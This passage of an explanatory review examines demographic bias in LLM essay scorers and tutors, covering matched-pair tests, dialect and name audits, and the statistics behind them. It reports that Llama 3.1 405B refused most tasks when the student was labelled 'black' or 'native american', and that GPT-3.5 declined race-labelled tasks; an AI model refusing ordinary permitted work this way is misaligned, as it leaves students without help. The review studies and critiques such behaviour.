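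*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) examined a more recent model, Google's Gemma, fine-tuned on 480 essays, including 83 by Chinese speakers but only 5 by Italian speakers. Among essays that human raters had placed in the same band, Gemma scored some language groups higher than others, but the number of training essays from each group did not explain the pattern. Korean and Spanish speakers had supplied similar numbers of essays (56 and 52), yet Gemma scored one group too low and the other too high. Across 11 language groups, the correlation between the number of training essays and score was −0.43 (p = 0.18).

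With so few groups, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect of the training mix. They also trained Gemma on only one mix. Still, the number of fine-tuning essays alone does not easily explain the Korean and Spanish results. Adding more essays by Korean speakers to the training data might not stop Gemma from scoring such essays too low.

*Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning* (2026) changes both the data and the training method. It adds a corpus written entirely by English learners to one in which they wrote about 13% of the essays, raising their share to roughly a third. It then trains the model to represent essays of similar quality by similar numbers, whoever wrote them. By Alloula and colleagues' account, a group's share of the data should matter less under this condition. But the added corpus has no essays by native speakers,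 so a model could confuse features of that corpus with features of learners' English.

### Training on another model's scores

Human scoring is expensive, so developers may want a large model to label the extra training data. North and Ormerod (2025), in *Cyborg Data*, tested this with 25,996 essays by US students in grades 6 to 12. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on a tenth of the human-scored training essays and had it score the rest. They then trained two much smaller models on the combined set.

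The method worked well on average accuracy. With it, the agreement between ELECTRA, a small model, and human scorers was 0.81 on a scale similar to kappa. This was the same as when humans had scored all the training data, and higher than the 0.66 it reached when trained on only the human-scored tenth. By this measure, the developer would save about 90% of the scoring cost.

But Llama graded more strictly than the humans, and the average label fell for nearly every demographic group. North and Ormerod write that the drop was larger for groups that already tended to get lower grades, but their averages only partly support this. The next table shows how far each group's average label moved from the human average, on a scale of 1 to 6, when humans had scored 10% or 20% of the essays.

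| Group | Human average | Change, 10% human | Change, 20% human |
|---|---|---|---|
| English learners | 2.72 | +0.03 | −0.09 |
| Native speakers | 3.40 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Students with a disability | 2.84 | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| Students without one | 3.48 | −0.09 | −0.08 |
| Economically disadvantaged | 3.05 | −0.06 | −0.09 |
| Not disadvantaged | 3.69 | −0.11 | −0.07 |

With 10% human scoring, the higher-scoring group in each pair lost more, but with 20%, the lower-scoring group lost slightly more. One possible reason is that Llama gave fewer top marks when it had fewer examples, which hurts groups with many strong essays. American Indian and Alaska Native students had a clearly larger drop, about 0.2 points in both cases, but the training set had only 68 of their essays.

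The group comparison also concerns the training labels, and the finished models did not simply become as strict as Llama. After training on the 10% mix, ModernBERT, the other small model, scored new essays higher on average than humans did. North and Ormerod therefore show that model-made labels can shift a group's scores in the training data, but not that students in those groups would receive lower final scores. The shift is still a good reason to compare model-made labels with human scores for each group before using them.

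### From detectors and scorers to LLM tutors

These experiments apply most directly to the parts of an LLM tutor that make a checkable judgement, such as whether an explanation is correct. Even there, the effects may differ in size. The ASSISTments detectors learned everything from a few thousand observations, whereas an LLM has already learned a great deal about English from pretraining, so the mix of students in a fine-tuning set may matter less. But a tutoring company may have only a few hundred good examples to fine-tune on, and Guo and colleagues found that the mix mattered when data were that scarce.

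A direct experiment would fine-tune the same LLM on equally large sets of tutoring conversations from different schools. Researchers would then give every version the same student work and measure how often it found the real mistake for each group of students. None of the experiments described here did this. They also didn't examine hints or comments, so they cannot show whether a more varied training set would make a tutor's explanations more equal.

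Guo and colleagues cite earlier research in which chatbots' speech recognition had trouble with non-native pronunciation. A reading tutor with this weakness could wrongly correct a child for reading a word in her own accent or dialect. Training on more recordings of children who speak that way should help, unless the people who labelled the recordings marked those pronunciations as reading errors.

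## Tests that change only the student's stated identity

Hints and comments have no single correct version, so researchers test them with matched pairs, which are two inputs that differ only in one sign of the student's identity. The easiest sign to change is a stated identity, such as "the student is Black".

### How a matched-pair test works

In the example of the ninth-grader who forgot to multiply the 4 by 3 in 3(2x + 4) − 2 = 16, a tester makes two copies of everything the model receives, including the developer's instructions, the problem and her wrong first step. The tester adds "The student is Black" to one copy and "The student is White" to the other, then sends both to the model. The tester scores the responses, for instance by counting the criticisms in each, and subtracts one score from the other. Because the student's work is the same in both copies, a difference in ability cannot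 explain a difference in scores.

A tester can't conclude much from one pair of responses, because LLMs choose their words partly at random and can respond differently to identical inputs. The tester therefore repeats the comparison with many pieces of student work and averages the differences. Some researchers reduce the randomness by setting the model's "temperature" to zero. This makes the test easier to reproduce, but the tutor that students use may run at a higher setting.

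Both copies of the prompt should describe the student, because adding any sentence about the student may change the response. In their study of writing feedback, Tan and colleagues identified words typical of comments to Black students. The models used these words 34% more often when the prompt described the student as White than when it gave no description. A tester who compared the "Black" prompt only with one that had no description would wrongly attribute all of the change to the student being Black.

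### How many pairs and comparisons

Suppose a tutor makes 0.2 fewer criticisms on average when the student is Black, and the differences between paired responses have a standard deviation of 2. The effect size is 0.2/2 = 0.1. For an 80% chance of detecting this effect at the 5% significance level, a tester needs about

n = ((1.960 + 0.842) / 0.1)² ≈ 785 pairs.

The 1.960 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the effect is half as large, the test needs four times as many pairs. With only 20 pairs, a tester would detect an effect of 0.1 about 7% of the time, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. A developer who finds no difference in 20 pairs has therefore learned very little about small differences. The pairs should also come from different pieces of work, since 785 repeats with one essay would mainly show how the model treats that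 essay.

Testing many groups, models and measures raises the chance of false alarms. Even if a tutor treats everyone equally, 100 comparisons at the 5% level will produce about five. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so a difference counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.0005. This stricter threshold raises the number of pairs needed in the example from 785 to about 1,870.

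A less strict method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings (the false discovery rate). The tester sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × (its position)/m, and counts it and all those before it as findings. Suppose four of ten comparisons give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012 and 0.018, and the other six give values above 0.05. The limits for the first four are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020, so all four count as findings. Only the first two would count under the Bonferroni method.

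Correction can change a study's conclusion. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a test by Vohra and Ravikiran of LLM decisions about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 preregistered comparisons remained significant after correction. Asking the model to rank applicants rather than rate them mattered about as much as the applicants' apparent demographic group. People testing tutors face a similar choice, since they can ask the model to pick a ready-made explanation or write its own.

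### Harder and easier explanations

In *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, Iain Weissburg and colleagues tried both approaches on nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They described a student with one of 27 labels, such as "low-income" or "Hispanic". In one task, the model chose among explanations of a subject at three or five levels of difficulty. In the other, it wrote an explanation, and the researchers scored it by averaging three readability formulas that estimate the US school grade needed to follow it.

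The study used more than 17,000 explanations, but that number does not measure how many responses the researchers compared. Most of the explanations were texts for the models to choose from, including 10,665 news articles for people learning English. The researchers ran the full range of experiments only on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B.

The two tasks sometimes gave opposite results. GPT-4o chose harder versions of news articles for physically disabled students than for able-bodied ones, but it wrote simpler explanations for disabled students. The writing task is probably more trustworthy. Weissburg and colleagues checked both tasks with labels that should obviously affect difficulty. In the writing task, the average reading level rose as expected, from about grade 7 for a child to about grade 20 for an expert. In the choosing task, many models picked easier texts for an "expert"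 than the researchers expected.

All three main models wrote simpler explanations for students described as disabled or low-income, while the results for race and sex were mixed. The content changed too. GPT-4o used apples and oranges to explain exchange rates to a low-income student, but suggested that a high-income student might be involved in international business. Models often answered the "Hispanic" student in Spanish, although the prompt was in English.

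Llama 3.1 405B refused to choose an explanation in more than 90% of cases when the label was "black" or "native american", and in fewer than 20% for every other label. The researchers removed these refusals before calculating the gaps in difficulty. But a tutor that refuses to help a student because of her race treats her worse than one that gives her an easier text, so a test should report refusals separately.

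### Two bias scores that hide the size of the gap

Weissburg and colleagues summarise their results with two scores. Let F_g be the average difficulty for group g within a category such as income. They first standardise it:

Z_g = (F_g − mean of F over the groups) / (standard deviation of F over the groups)

Mean absolute bias (MAB) is the average of |Z_g| over the groups. Maximum difference bias (MDB) is the highest Z_g minus the lowest. The table applies these definitions to two invented tutors, with difficulty measured in school grades.

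| | Low income | Middle income | High income | MAB | MDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor A | 8.0 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 0.82 | 2.45 |
| Tutor B | 9.9 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 0.82 | 2.45 |

For tutor A, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 1.63, so the three values of Z are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Tutor B has the same Z values because its gaps and its standard deviation are smaller by the same factor. The two tutors therefore get identical scores, even though tutor A's explanations for rich and poor students are four grades apart and tutor B's are only a fifth of a grade apart.

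As defined, the scores depend on the number of groups in a category and how evenly they are spaced, and the size of the gap cancels out. The paper concludes that bias was highest for income and disability and lowest for sex and race. If the researchers calculated the scores this way, that ranking does not show where the gaps were largest. Their significance tests found differences too consistent to be chance in nearly every category, but even a very small difference can be consistent. A developer should report the gap in its original units, which here are school grades.

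### Students described in more detail

*Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026) used longer descriptions of university students. Descriptions of Indian students gave their caste, income, college type, location, school board, gender, disability status and language of schooling. Descriptions of American students gave similar details, with race instead of caste. The researchers sampled 100 descriptions per country from about 5,000 possible combinations and tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-OSS 20B on maths and on problems from India's engineering entrance exam.

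Every model gave high-income students more complex explanations than low-income students. The effect sizes ranged from d = 0.21 to d = 0.81, where d is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. The largest came from Qwen when it was prompted to act as the student and choose a ready-made solution, which tutors don't do. On the same maths problems, the largest income effect in written explanations was 0.42, from GPT-4o. At the low end, GPT-4o mini wrote at grade 11.11 for high-income Indian students and 10.68 for low-income ones, a difference of less than half a grade.

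After correction for the false discovery rate, most comparisons by race, caste and gender showed no significant difference. Disability had a larger effect, but not always in the same direction. GPT-4o mini wrote simpler explanations for disabled American students (grade level 10.70 versus 11.57), while GPT-OSS 20B wrote slightly more complex ones for disabled Indian students. A developer who switches models therefore can't assume that earlier test results still apply.

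The widest gap, 2.55 grades, was between the most privileged and the most marginalised descriptions. This is much larger than the typical effect of any one attribute, partly because the two descriptions differ in many ways at once. If the researchers chose this pair because their averages were furthest apart, chance also widened the gap. The highest and lowest of 100 averages that differ only by chance are typically about five standard errors apart.

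Gupta and colleagues also conclude that disadvantages compound, meaning that the combined gap is larger than the sum of the separate effects. One of their arguments is that reading levels varied more as they added attributes to the student's description. But this would also happen if the effects only added up. Suppose low income lowers the reading level by 0.4 grades and disability lowers it by 0.9. The gap between a student with both and a student with neither would then be 1.3 grades, which is wider than either gap alone. To demonstrate compounding in this example, they would need to show that the combined gap is reliably larger than 1.3 grades.

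### Comments on the same essay

Tan and colleagues studied whether tutors praised the student and what they corrected, which an explanation's reading level doesn't measure, in comments on 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders. Half the essays were about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-like landform on Mars is natural. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B each commented on every essay, first given no description of the student and then given one sentence about the student's race, gender, achievement, motivation or learning needs.

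To find the words typical of each description, the researchers compared the odds of each word in two sets of comments. Suppose "great" appears 300 times in 100,000 words of comments to Black students and 200 times in 100,000 words to White students. The log-odds ratio is

ln[(300/99,700) / (200/99,800)] ≈ 0.41.

Its standard error is about 0.09, so z is about 4.5, far above the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. The actual method also adjusts for rare words.

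Comments to Black students used words such as "great", "excellent" and "powerful" more often than comments to White students did, and words such as "unclear", "evidence" and "should" less often. This fits the human pattern of more praise and less criticism. The pattern was partly different for Hispanic students. The models wrote more about English and vocabulary and less about evidence and reasoning, which resembled their comments to English learners. One GPT-4o comment suggested that the Hispanic student add "family responsibilities" to the essay as an example. Girls got more affectionate comments, with words like "love" and "wonderful".

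The researchers then took the 20 most typical words for each description and measured their share of all the words in the comments, leaving out common words and words about the essay topic.

| Description | Share without description | Share with description | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.0% | 2.9% | 180% |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | 3.7% | 118% |
| Asian | 2.4% | 3.9% | 59% |
| Female | 6.1% | 6.7% | 9% |
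| English learner | 4.9% | 8.7% | 78% |
| Learning disability | 3.3% | 6.6% | 102% |

The 180% increase for Black students amounts to about two more of these words in every hundred. It is also probably too high, because the researchers chose the 20 words from the same comments in which they then counted them. If the comments contained 2,000 different words and the description had no effect, chance alone would still make about 50 words for any one model pass the test for being typical of Black students, and those words would make up a larger share of the comments for Black students.

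Chance alone probably did not produce the whole list, because Tan and colleagues kept only words that were significant in more than one model. In the invented case, this rule would leave about seven words if the models' chance results were independent. But even when a word has a real effect, choosing the words with the strongest results tends to exaggerate the size of that effect. The usual solution is to choose the words using half the essays and count them in the other half.

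A related check suggests that the lists depend heavily on the assignment. When the researchers analysed the two essay topics separately, the lists for learning needs and motivation overlapped by 63–72%, but those for race and gender overlapped by only 24–38%. Many of the words that didn't overlap were near-synonyms, so the theme may carry over to a new assignment better than the percentages do. Word counts also miss context, since "polished" could be praise or a request to improve the essay. Independent readers could settle this by counting the criticisms in each set of comments without knowing how the prompt had described the student.

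### Gender in the prompt and in the essay

Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, compared whole comments rather than selected words. They tested six models on 600 student essays that contained gendered words. They converted each comment into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the distance between two comments by the angle between their lists. They then shuffled the group labels 5,000 times to estimate how large the average distance would be if gender made no difference.

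In one experiment, the prompt identified the writer as John at an all-boys school, Emily at an all-girls school or Alex at a mixed school. Feedback from GPT-5 mini (d = 0.20), GPT-4o mini (0.62) and Llama 3 8B (1.19) differed between John and Emily. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two DeepSeek models showed no measurable difference. Because the name, the pronoun and the type of school all changed together, the differences may not be due to gender alone.

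In the other experiment, Du and colleagues swapped gendered words within the essays, such as "he" and "she". Changing male words to female ones shifted the feedback in all six models, with effect sizes of 0.26 to 0.29, but changing female words to male ones had no significant effect. These results provide little evidence of how the models respond to the student's own identity, because "he" or "she" in an essay usually refers to someone else.

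The contrast between the two directions is also hard to interpret because they used different essays and some swaps changed the essay's subject. For example, "Seagoing Cowboys" became "Seagoing Cowgirls", and GPT-4o mini repeated the new name in its feedback. The distance measure would count this as a difference even if the advice were the same. Reversing the swaps in the feedback before measuring the distance would remove much of the problem.

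As a control, the researchers also submitted 300 unchanged essays a second time. Their test still gave p-values below 0.05 for three of the six models. The differences between the two submissions were no larger than 0.0003, while those from the male-to-female swaps were at least 0.0075, so random variation between responses does not explain the main result. But a developer who looked only at p-values would have mistaken the differences between identical sets of essays for bias.

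Du and colleagues examined how the feedback differed using samples from groups of responses that were clearly separated by gender. In these samples, GPT-4o mini used the most language that supports a student's autonomy, such as "you could explore", for John (28 per 100 words), followed by Emily (27.1) and Alex (25.5). These differences are small, and samples picked because they differ will exaggerate the typical contrast. The results are better used as ideas for a new test than as evidence that girls get more controlling feedback.

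### Is simpler text worse teaching?

The studies of explanations treat reading level as a measure of difficulty, but the formulas consider only the length of words and sentences. One of them, the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, is

0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

Consider two hints for the ninth-grader:

- "Multiply both terms by 3. Then add the constants."
- "Distribute the coefficient across the parenthetical expression before combining constants."

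The first scores about grade 2 and the second about grade 19, although the mathematical advice is the same. Most ninth-graders would be better off with the first.

Two explanations from Gupta and colleagues illustrate why the grade-level score is a poor measure of quality. Qwen explained a circuit problem at grade 18.7 for a high-income student at one of India's most prestigious engineering institutes, and at grade 8.4 for a disabled, low-income student at a state college. Both explanations make the mistake of subtracting the lamp's 100 volts from the supply's 200 volts to get the voltage across the capacitor. In this alternating-current circuit the two voltages peak at different times, so the correct answer is √(200² − 100²), or about 173 volts. But only the first student received the later steps, because the model used so much of its limited space explaining basic concepts to the second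 student that it ran out.

Gupta and colleagues argue that a tutor should not set the reading level by a student's background, even if some students benefit from the simpler version. They do not claim that any particular level is best.

However, the prompts in both studies of explanations encouraged the models to do this. Weissburg and colleagues told the model to choose a level "based on your estimation of their abilities" and gave it a label but no work by the student. To treat everyone the same, the model would have had to ignore the instruction. They acknowledge that a tutor would gather more information over time and might correct itself. A better test would include some of the student's work in both copies and check whether the label still matters when the model has better evidence of ability.

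The essay tests changed only the description of the student, and the feedback still changed in several models. These tests also give stronger reason for concern about teaching. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, points out that extra encouragement could build confidence but cannot replace specific criticism. More help with grammar may be appropriate for English learners, but it becomes a problem when it replaces comments on their ideas. In *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback*, Tan (2026) adds that a teacher may have good reasons to begin with praise for a particular student, whereas the models applied the same pattern to everyone with a given label.

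Removing the description does not guarantee good feedback either, since a tutor could treat all students equally and still discourage them. Without a description, about 11% of the words that Tan and colleagues counted were typical of comments to low-achieving students, such as "unclear", "error" and "spelling".

### What a real tutor would know

The Hechinger Report points out that few teachers would type "the student is Black" before asking for comments on an essay, though a linked student profile might supply the label. Labels for learning needs and past achievement seem more likely to reach a tutor than labels for race, because schools use them to plan teaching. The results for English learners and students with learning disabilities may therefore matter more in practice than the more striking percentages for race.

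Users can sometimes leave the labels out. Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher in Texas who built her own writing coach, avoids giving it context about specific students, she said in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students’ Writing When It Knows Their Race* (Sparks, 2026). She might instead specify that a student usually writes one to three sentences and should aim for four or five, which gives the model something relevant to adapt to. The model would still receive names and writing style, and stated-identity tests cannot measure how strongly a tutor would react to those weaker signs. These tests also examine single responses, while tests of whole conversations, such as the one by Zhao and colleagues, can follow a difference over several turns.

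Most of the models in these four studies are as old as GPT-4o or older. The newest, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came out in 2025. Du and colleagues found a smaller effect of stated gender in GPT-5 mini than in GPT-4o mini and detected none in Gemini 2.5 Pro, so newer models may react less to it. But they did not vary race, disability or income, and developers may have reduced one kind of bias without reducing the others. Tan and colleagues doubt that larger models alone will solve the problem.

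A developer can find out by repeating the test on the model it plans to release. Detecting a small effect takes 785 pairs, or only 1,570 short responses, and the developer can reuse the same student work for each new version. It is harder to decide beforehand which differences would be unacceptable, and to find readers to judge whether the comments differ in quality as well as wording.

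## Tests that use names, dialect and other indirect signs of identity

A tutor that is never told a student's race still receives the student's writing and usually a name. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, note that people can talk to a chatbot without mentioning their identity but can't avoid writing in some dialect. A tester can therefore keep the matched-pair method and replace the label with an indirect sign. The ninth-grader might be called Latoya in one copy and Susan in the other, or ask "Why my answer wrong?" in one and "Why is my answer wrong?" in the other.

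These tests are closer to real use than tests that state the student's identity in a label, but their results are harder to interpret. A name suggests several things about the student at once, while a label adds only one fact, and a change of dialect alters the question itself.

### What a name suggests

Tan and colleagues cite earlier research in which names alone changed models' responses. Baldwin, in *Audit-style framework for evaluating bias in large language models* (2025), switched to names because, in early trials that stated the students' race, GPT-3.5 often replied that race was irrelevant and did not do the task.

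The task was to decide which of two students should receive a maths award. Both had the same total score on a 20-question test. One had a first name common among Black women, such as Latoya or Lakisha, and the other had one common among White women, such as Susan or Linda. Baldwin swapped the answers and the order of the names so that neither the answers nor the order could explain a consistent preference.

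GPT-3.5 made a choice in 1,596 of 2,000 cases and picked the student with the Black-associated name in 66.5% of those. GPT-4 made a choice in 567 cases and picked that student in 51.3% of them, which is not significantly different from half. With so few choices, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so a real preference of 55% would be compatible with the result. Not choosing was arguably the better response, since the scores were equal.

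Baldwin took the names from mortgage applications, so they are adults' names. When Baldwin asked GPT-4 about them, it associated Linda and Susan with the mid-20th century. The two groups of names may therefore suggest different ages as well as different races, and they may also suggest different incomes. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that a name rarely points to a single attribute, although names have been a standard tool since a 2004 experiment in which employers responded differently to otherwise identical résumés. If a tutor gives Lakisha easier problems than Susan, it may be reacting to presumed poverty rather than race. Lakisha is worse off either way, but a developer who misreads the cause may try the wrong remedy. Using many names for each race, including names typical of richer and poorer families, would help to separate the effects of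 race and income.

### A procedure for testing dialects

Harvey and colleagues propose a five-step test that outsiders can run with only an ordinary user's access. They explain it with a hypothetical audit of Khanmigo.

The auditor first chooses a chatbot and a way to question it. Typing into the real product is slow. An auditor who knows the underlying model and can obtain the developer's instructions can build a copy and question that faster, but the copy may lack some of the product's parts. Khanmigo uses a calculator, for example, so the auditor should not blame Khanmigo for arithmetic errors made by a copy without one.

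Next, the auditor collects realistic messages. Khan Academy has published outlines of questions for students to ask and a dataset of real conversations. In the third step, speakers of each dialect rewrite the messages, or software rewrites them and speakers check the result. The auditor can also add typing errors, since students make them.

In the fourth step, the auditor defines a good response and then sends every version to the chatbot. Refusing to give a direct answer is usually poor service from a shop's chatbot, but it may be good teaching from a tutor. A good response from Khanmigo would be accurate and guide the student over several turns without revealing the solution. Finally, the auditor compares the quality of the responses across dialects and, if the test used a copy of the chatbot, checks a small sample against the real product.

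Harvey and colleagues tried this procedure on Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, rather than on Khanmigo, and they asked single questions without continuing the conversation. Some tutoring organisations have tested their own systems, as in UPchieve's *Investigating Racial Bias in AI-Powered Math Assessments*.

Researchers tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, with questions that Amazon had suggested or reported customers asking. They rewrote the questions in African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English, then made each version progressively less formal by removing capitals, removing punctuation and adding typos. This produced 720 prompts, including those in standard American English. Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers to the African American, Indian and Singaporean versions than to the standard ones. Typos made the problem worse, because Rufus interpreted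 misspelled questions less accurately when they were also in one of these dialects.

Much of the trouble came from questions that omitted a form of "to be", as African American and Singaporean English often do ("This jacket machine washable?"). Rufus responded to 25 of 36 such questions (69%) by searching for other products instead of answering. When the same questions included the verb, it failed on 6 of 108 (6%).

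This difference is very large, but it may not carry over to a tutor. Without "is", the question resembles a customer's search query, which could make a shopping assistant especially likely to misread it. The 144 prompts also appear to be versions of only about six questions. A tutor's developer can still check, as this test did, whether one common grammatical feature causes most of the failures.

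The researchers also built a copy of Rufus on GPT-4o mini. The copy matched the real Rufus more than 90% of the time on whether a response was "unsure", meaning that it asked for clarification or claimed not to have the information. This figure may overstate their similarity, because if unsure responses are rare, two unrelated systems will match most of the time by chance. Kappa corrects for this.

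### Written by speakers or by software

The quality of a dialect test depends on who writes the dialect. Harvey and colleagues criticise a collection of tweets in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), which earlier studies had paired with "translations" into standard English. The translators often removed swear words and made the text more formal. In over 10% of pairs, the AAVE tweet contained more swearing, so a model that reacted badly to it may have been reacting to the swearing rather than the dialect.

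LLMs are also poorly suited to rewriting questions in a dialect, because they tend to exaggerate it into a caricature. Harvey and colleagues instead used Multi-VALUE, a program that inserts grammatical features documented by linguists. It mostly leaves vocabulary unchanged, and it covers far more features for some dialects than for others. Many of its Chicano English questions were identical to the standard ones, while some Appalachian questions contained so many changes that the researchers discarded them and generated new ones. A tutor may therefore do worse on one dialect partly because those questions were edited more. The researchers add that such a test can show evidence of bias against text in a dialect but not against the people who speak it.

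Artificial dialect can also understate a problem. Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, hired 13 AAVE speakers to rewrite 1,216 problems in programming, maths, logic and planning. Across 13 models from 2024 or earlier, average accuracy fell from 60% on the original problems to 53% on the rewritten ones. Accuracy fell less when the researchers used rules to insert AAVE grammar instead, even when they inserted as many features as the rules allowed. The speakers had also used phrases that the rules didn't cover, such as "wrap it up".

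GPT-4o's average score fell from 83% in standard English to 72% in AAVE, but most of the drop came from the planning problems, and its maths results barely changed. The published results seem to have the maths and logic labels swapped, because the maths set has 300 problems and only the scores labelled "logic" are possible with that number. If so, GPT-4o solved 280 of the 300 maths problems in standard English and 279 in AAVE, or 285 and 276 when told to reason step by step.

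Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, used Multi-VALUE to reword multiple-choice questions and reported accuracy losses of up to about 20 percentage points. That figure covers only questions the model had answered correctly in standard English. Accuracy on these starts at 100% and can only fall, so almost any rewording would appear harmful. By this measure, GPT-4o mini lost 7.7 points in African American English on a broad set of exam questions. When the researchers counted all the reworded questions, the loss was only 2.3 points on that set and 0.7 on science questions.

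Three grammatical features, including the omission of "to be", each accounted for at least 45% of the loss on the questions where it applied. A developer could collect examples of those features first.

Adding typos to a test is no substitute for including dialects. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), models showed more bias against dialect than against standard German in which a program had randomly altered about half the words. Lin and colleagues likewise found that the larger models they checked did worse on AAVE than on misspelled standard English that was equally hard for the models to predict.

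### Scoring maths answers and essays

*Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems* (Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues, 2025) used 394 answers that real students wrote in ASSISTments, each containing one of four AAVE features, such as "I done it this way" or "They be similar". The answers came from 75 schools, mostly in the southern United States, that were likely to have many AAVE speakers. The researchers copied each answer, changing only that feature to standard English, and had GPT-4o score both versions from 0 to 4. One prompt didn't mention dialect, and the other listed the four features and told the model not to penalise them.

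| Average score | Original answer | One feature standardised |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without dialect | 1.36 | 1.39 |
| Prompt mentioning AAVE | 1.70 | 1.67 |

Changing the feature made no significant difference with either prompt, but changing the prompt raised scores by 0.34 points for the original answers and 0.28 for the standardised ones.

The first result is weaker evidence of fairness than it seems. Most of the standardised answers still contained other non-standard grammar, so the test measured the effect of one feature rather than the whole dialect. The results are compatible with a penalty of up to 0.13 points. The range of uncertainty is about as wide as it would be for two unrelated sets of answers, which suggests that the calculation did not benefit from the pairing. Standardising also reversed the mathematical meaning of at least one answer, changing "no one can't pay no more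 than 12$" to "any one can pay more than 12$".

The prompt's effect is also mostly unrelated to dialect, because the standardised answers gained nearly as much. Another change in the second prompt, which no longer required a complete explanation for full marks, could raise anybody's score. Only the extra 0.06 points for the original answers might be specific to dialect, and the researchers did not test whether that difference was more than chance.

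Grading essays leaves a model more room for judgement. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 20 answers each for maths, programming and essay writing, then rewrote each answer in three ways. They told two models to ignore grammar, style and informal language when grading. The table shows how many points the rewritten essays lost on average, on a scale of 1 to 10.

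| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Maths and programming scores hardly changed, even when an explanation began "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides". But the maths answers were correct, and the models gave most of them nearly full marks. The maths scores are weak evidence of how the models would grade partly correct answers, where a grader must decide how much the student understood.

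The essay penalties are large, but they are evidence of bias only if the rewritten essays are as good as the originals, which is harder to ensure for an argument than for an equation. Because the researchers gave the instruction to ignore style in every case, their results show that it did not remove the penalties, but not whether it reduced them.

A tutor could score an essay fairly and still "correct" the student's grammar with a wrong explanation. Siedahmed and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which GPT-4 misidentified parts of speech in its comments on essays containing AAVE.

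### Signs of social class

A student's work can also reveal social class. *Dollar General or Whole Foods?*, a paper presented at the 2026 meeting of the American Educational Research Association, describes a test with two versions of the same maths work. In one, the details include a Tesla, violin recitals and the student's mother buying organic quinoa at Whole Foods. In the other, they include a pickup truck, quinceañeras and the mother buying rice at Dollar General. Both versions have four correct answers out of six, so both should score 67%. Eight models scored each version 30 times.

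| Model | Lower-class score minus upper-class score (points out of 100) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −10.17 | <0.001 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −2.13 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o mini | +1.00 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 nano, Claude Haiku 3, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0 | – |
| All eight models | −1.41 | 0.016 |

The abstract gives the overall difference without its minus sign, but the average of the eight results is −1.41. *GenAI and Equity*, a 2025 presentation by Warr that uses the same example, gives average scores of 97.23 for the upper-class version and 95.82 for the lower-class one. Gemini 2.0 Flash accounts for about 90% of this difference, so the overall p-value is weak evidence about LLMs in general.

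The test could not show whether the five models with no difference were fair, because they gave both versions full marks every time, even though a third of the answers were wrong. Missing those mistakes is a more serious fault in a tutor than a difference of one or two points. The lower-class student's average was also slightly closer to the correct score, so the wealthier student's apparent advantage was that her mistakes were more likely to go unnoticed.

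The test used only one pair, so it can't show that the models react to class in general. A mention of quinceañeras also suggests that a student is Hispanic, and any one of the details might have changed the scores. A stronger test would use dozens of worksheets and vary these details separately.

### Are indirect signs weaker than stated identity?

It is hard to tell whether a name or dialect has a smaller effect than a label, because researchers calculate effect sizes differently. Jadhav and colleagues report an effect size of 4.25 for informal essays, ten times the largest income effect that Gupta and colleagues found in written maths explanations, but the two figures are on different scales. Jadhav and colleagues divided the average loss by the variation in the losses, which was only about 0.45 points because nearly every essay lost a similar amount. Gupta and colleagues divided by the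 variation in the scores themselves. The average loss for informal essays, 1.9 points out of 10, is still large.

Studies that test the same model with both indirect signs and stated identity are more informative, and they show that neither consistently has the larger effect. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro's feedback changed with gendered words in an essay but not with the writer's stated gender, while Llama 3 8B's feedback changed much more with stated gender. Zhao and colleagues found that names affected Llama 3.1 8B more than stated identity did, and that the reverse was true for GPT-5 mini.

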